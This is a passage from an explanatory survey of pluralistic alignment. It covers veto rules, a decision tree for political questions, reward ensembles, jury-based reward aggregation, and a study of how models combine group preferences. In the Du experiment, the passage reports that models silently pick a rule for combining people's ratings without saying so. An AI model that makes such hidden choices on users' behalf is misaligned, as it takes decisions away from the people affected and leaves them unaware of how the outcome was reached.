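Suppose a company is considering five policies for political advice: refusing, presenting several views, using values that users state, using values inferred from their past chats, and recommending the same vote to everyone. Seventy percent of people approve of using inferred values, while the other 30% disapprove and rank it last. If a policy needs only 50% approval, the company may use inferred values. Under the minority veto it may not, because a group of 30% can block a policy if they prefer more than 70% of the policies to it, and this group prefers four of the five (80%).

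The minority would lose its veto over using inferred values if the list included a sixth policy that it liked even less, such as selling those values to political campaigns. It would then prefer only four of the six policies (67%) to using inferred values. As with near-copies of responses, whoever draws up the list of options can affect the result.

Dong and colleagues also propose a compromise that makes it harder for a minority to block popular options. They compared rules on five datasets, including political elections and moral decisions. On every dataset, rules that lacked one of the three protections in theory also violated it in practice.

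### A decision tree for political questions

Even with limits on personalization, a model still has to choose which kind of answer to give. For political questions, Fisher and colleagues propose a decision tree that starts with whether the user wants information or an opinion. If the user wants information, the model checks whether the facts are contested and, if so, whether the user is asking in good faith. If the user wants an opinion, the model checks whether the request forces a viewpoint, whether people really debate the matter, and whether a balanced overview is feasible.

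| Request | What the tree finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Where to vote | Uncontested fact | Direct answer |
| Whether slavery should exist | Opinion with little or no debate | Direct answer |
| A view on gun control | Debated, and an overview is feasible | Several views |
| Who the best president is | Debated, with too many views to cover | Partial information |
| An argument for one side on gun control | Forced viewpoint | One side, with its slant labeled |
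| How long "they" can keep a conspiracy secret | Contested facts, bad faith | Refusal |

The tree is easy to inspect and avoids treating every political question alike. Its weakest point is the test for contested facts. Fisher and colleagues name climate change as a typical topic for this branch, so a sincere question about whether humans are causing global warming could get an answer that presents several views, which would be false balance. They acknowledge that this question is a difficult case.

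The test for bad faith is also doubtful. Someone who asks a loaded question about a conspiracy may still believe the answer. A factual correction would probably help more than a refusal, which could look like part of the cover-up. None of the ten models that Fisher and colleagues tested refused such questions. GPT-4o mostly presented several views, although the automatic labels for these answers matched human judgments only 59% of the time.

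The tree also has no branch for adapting an answer to the user or for deciding on behalf of a group. As an alternative to fixed rules, Fisher and colleagues suggest letting people's choices between responses determine which technique a model uses. This handles unusual questions better, but it brings back aggregation and, as they note, the risk of majority bias.

### Ten reward functions for a 70–30 split

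A developer can also train a system that supports several kinds of response and choose among them later. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with a small collection of them, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its functions split over any two responses in the same proportions as the raters do. For responses *a* and *b*, this means

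sum over j of α_j · 1[r_j(a) > r_j(b)] = p(a, b),

where α_j is the weight of function r_j, the bracketed term is 1 if that function prefers *a* and 0 otherwise, and p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer *a*.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer *a* to *b*. In a calibrated ensemble of ten equally weighted functions, seven score *a* higher and three score *b* higher, which matches the raters' split, so the squared error is zero. A single function has to rank either *a* or *b* first, which counts as 100% or 0% support for *a*, so its squared error is at least (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

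For this one pair, two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would be enough. More become useful when raters split differently on other pairs, because each function must rank all the responses consistently. The procedure builds the ensemble one function at a time:

1. Fit a function to the shares of raters who prefer each response. Here it ranks *a* first and overstates support for *a* by 0.3.
2. Fit the next function to the remaining error, which pushes it toward *b*.
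3. Adjust all the weights to reduce the total error, then repeat.

Once trained, the ensemble can provide three kinds of answer. Each function gets its own policy, and the developer decides how to use the policies.

- **Sampling:** The system picks a policy at random, according to the weights. Over many conversations, about 70% of users get *a* and 30% get *b*.
- **A set of answers:** The system asks every policy, then shows the different answers or combines them into one statement.
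- **Matching:** The system uses the policy that best fits a preference the user has declared.

Sampling among policies prevents preference collapse, because strong optimization may make each policy give the same answer every time, but it doesn't change the 70–30 split between policies. Sampling suits stories and pictures better than political questions, where each user would see only one side, chosen at random.

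A set of answers avoids this, although the developer must decide whether seven similar answers should count as seven or as one. Matching a user to a function needs more caution. The training data don't identify raters, so the developer can't tell whether the 30% who prefer *b* also disagree with the majority on another question. A function could therefore combine opinions that few people hold together, and a user who matches it on one question may not match it on the next.

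Ensembles don't have to be large. If a developer copied the rankings of k randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error for a pair of responses would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of raters who prefer the first response. This is never more than 1/(4k), so with ten functions the typical error would be at most 16 percentage points. But nobody observes raters' full rankings, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so their step-by-step procedure only approximates one.

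They tested it on four datasets with ensembles of up to eight functions. Two to four functions often achieved a lower error than any single function could, and the improvement leveled off at about six. The comparison assumes that a single function always picks one response outright, although the score gap in a Bradley–Terry model can also express a 70–30 split. The functions ranked sample responses quite differently from one another, but the researchers didn't train a full policy for each, so the results don't show how the finished chatbots would behave.

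Halpern and colleagues also show that developers can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population, with little loss of calibration. This could filter out extreme views, but the test measures how unpopular a view is rather than how harmful. For highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split in opinion.

### A jury of personal rewards

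Sampling reproduces a disagreement without resolving it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses personal rewards to reach a collective decision, in three stages:

1. Learn a few shared reward components from many people's comparisons, and a short list of weights for each person.
2. For each prompt, have the language model propose several answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
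3. As values change, collect a few comparisons from new people, fit only their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

Every user can get the same answer, but unlike in ordinary RLHF, anyone with access to the rankings can check how the jury reached it. A developer can also change the voting rule without retraining the reward models.

Freedman tested the design on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and set by hand how much they cared about six moral concerns, such as equality, authority and purity. The fitted rewards ranked pairs of answers correctly 86–91% of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

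When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality voting and instant runoff most often picked the 16th-century jury's favorite answer, while Borda and Copeland picked the 20th-century jury's. The jurors were invented, so the results aren't evidence about real changes in values. But they show that the choice of voting rule still matters when each person's preferences are learned separately, especially when jurors disagree strongly.

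Freedman also proved a limit on how far a jury can fall behind the population. If jurors come from the last ω periods, and the population's values move by at most δ per period, then

distance from current values ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

With five periods, the last term is 2δ. A longer window provides more jurors, but their values are older on average. The bound doesn't cover values that the original reward components can't express, so a new moral concern could require new components.

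### Three requests

The table applies the three responses to a question of style, a question of values and a decision for a group.

| Request | Aggregate | Personalize | Stay neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain compound interest in a suitable format | Gives new users a reasonable default | Gives each user the format they prefer | Repeats the explanation in several formats |
| Should abortion be legal? | Can give everyone the majority's answer | Can give users only their own side | Sets out the main positions |
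| Divide one shared budget | Produces a decision | Can represent each person's wishes, but can't give each a different outcome | Explains the options without choosing one |

Personalization is clearly best for explaining compound interest. Giving one user a worked example and another a formula harms nobody else, and a wrong guess about which one a user prefers is easy to correct. The facts still have to stay the same, so even a short version for an impatient borrower should include that unpaid interest can increase the debt.

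On abortion, Fisher and colleagues' decision tree leads to an answer that presents several views. An assistant can still adjust the reading level or begin with a concern the user raised, as long as it also presents the opposing case. If the user asks for the strongest argument on one side, the assistant can provide it and say it is one-sided. Conservatives in PARETO gave balanced answers on abortion much lower approval than answers favoring their own side, so a developer who looked only at approval would be tempted to personalize further.

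A shared budget is different because the money can be spent in only one way. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) lists two people's ratings of five options, which could be five ways to divide a budget between two departments.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First department's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second department's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
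| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C is the best choice by sum and D by maximin. An agent can explain both cases fairly, but the departments still need one budget. If the agent abstains, last year's division may stay in place, or the departments may get no money. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose an action.

Language models tend to choose a rule for combining people's ratings without mentioning that they have done so. Du gave three models 1,200 sets of ratings on which two such rules favored different options. When the prompt didn't specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models picked an option in 93–98% of cases. When the prompt reserved that decision for the users, the models almost never picked one. They explained which rule led to which option and asked which to use.

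When the prompt left the decision to the models, they always picked an option, but they used different rules. On artificial ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest summed rating 79% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 81% and Claude Sonnet 5 only 53%. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8–20% of cases. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, so the differences don't come from an inability to apply the rules. This is another case of hidden aggregation, which here happens when the agent makes a decision rather than during its training.

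The experiment involved only two people and explicit ratings, and real groups seldom state their preferences so clearly. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models used for participatory budgeting could report a consensus that the data don't contain. In a test of group travel planning described in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), agents missed some participants' preferences and produced uneven outcomes.

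Asking the user which rule to apply is better than choosing silently, but it isn't enough when the user is only one of the people affected. In Du's example, one set of ratings belongs to the user and the other to someone else. If the user is the second department's manager, they can choose the sum rule and get C, which the first department rates at 1.

Giving each department its own agent doesn't remove the conflict either. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The results were consistent with no agent taking responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped, except in the largest teams. But ranking by value is already a welfare rule, and the experiment measured success by the total value of completed jobs, so it doesn't show whether the researchers would have considered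 the result fair.

Freedman's jury suits this kind of decision better than an ensemble that produces several answers. With the two departments as jurors, Borda's rule would pick D, since rankings don't record how strongly the second department wants C. It is up to the departments to decide, preferably before they see the options, whether that is a flaw or a protection against exaggerated ratings. If they share a budget every month, they could also take turns.
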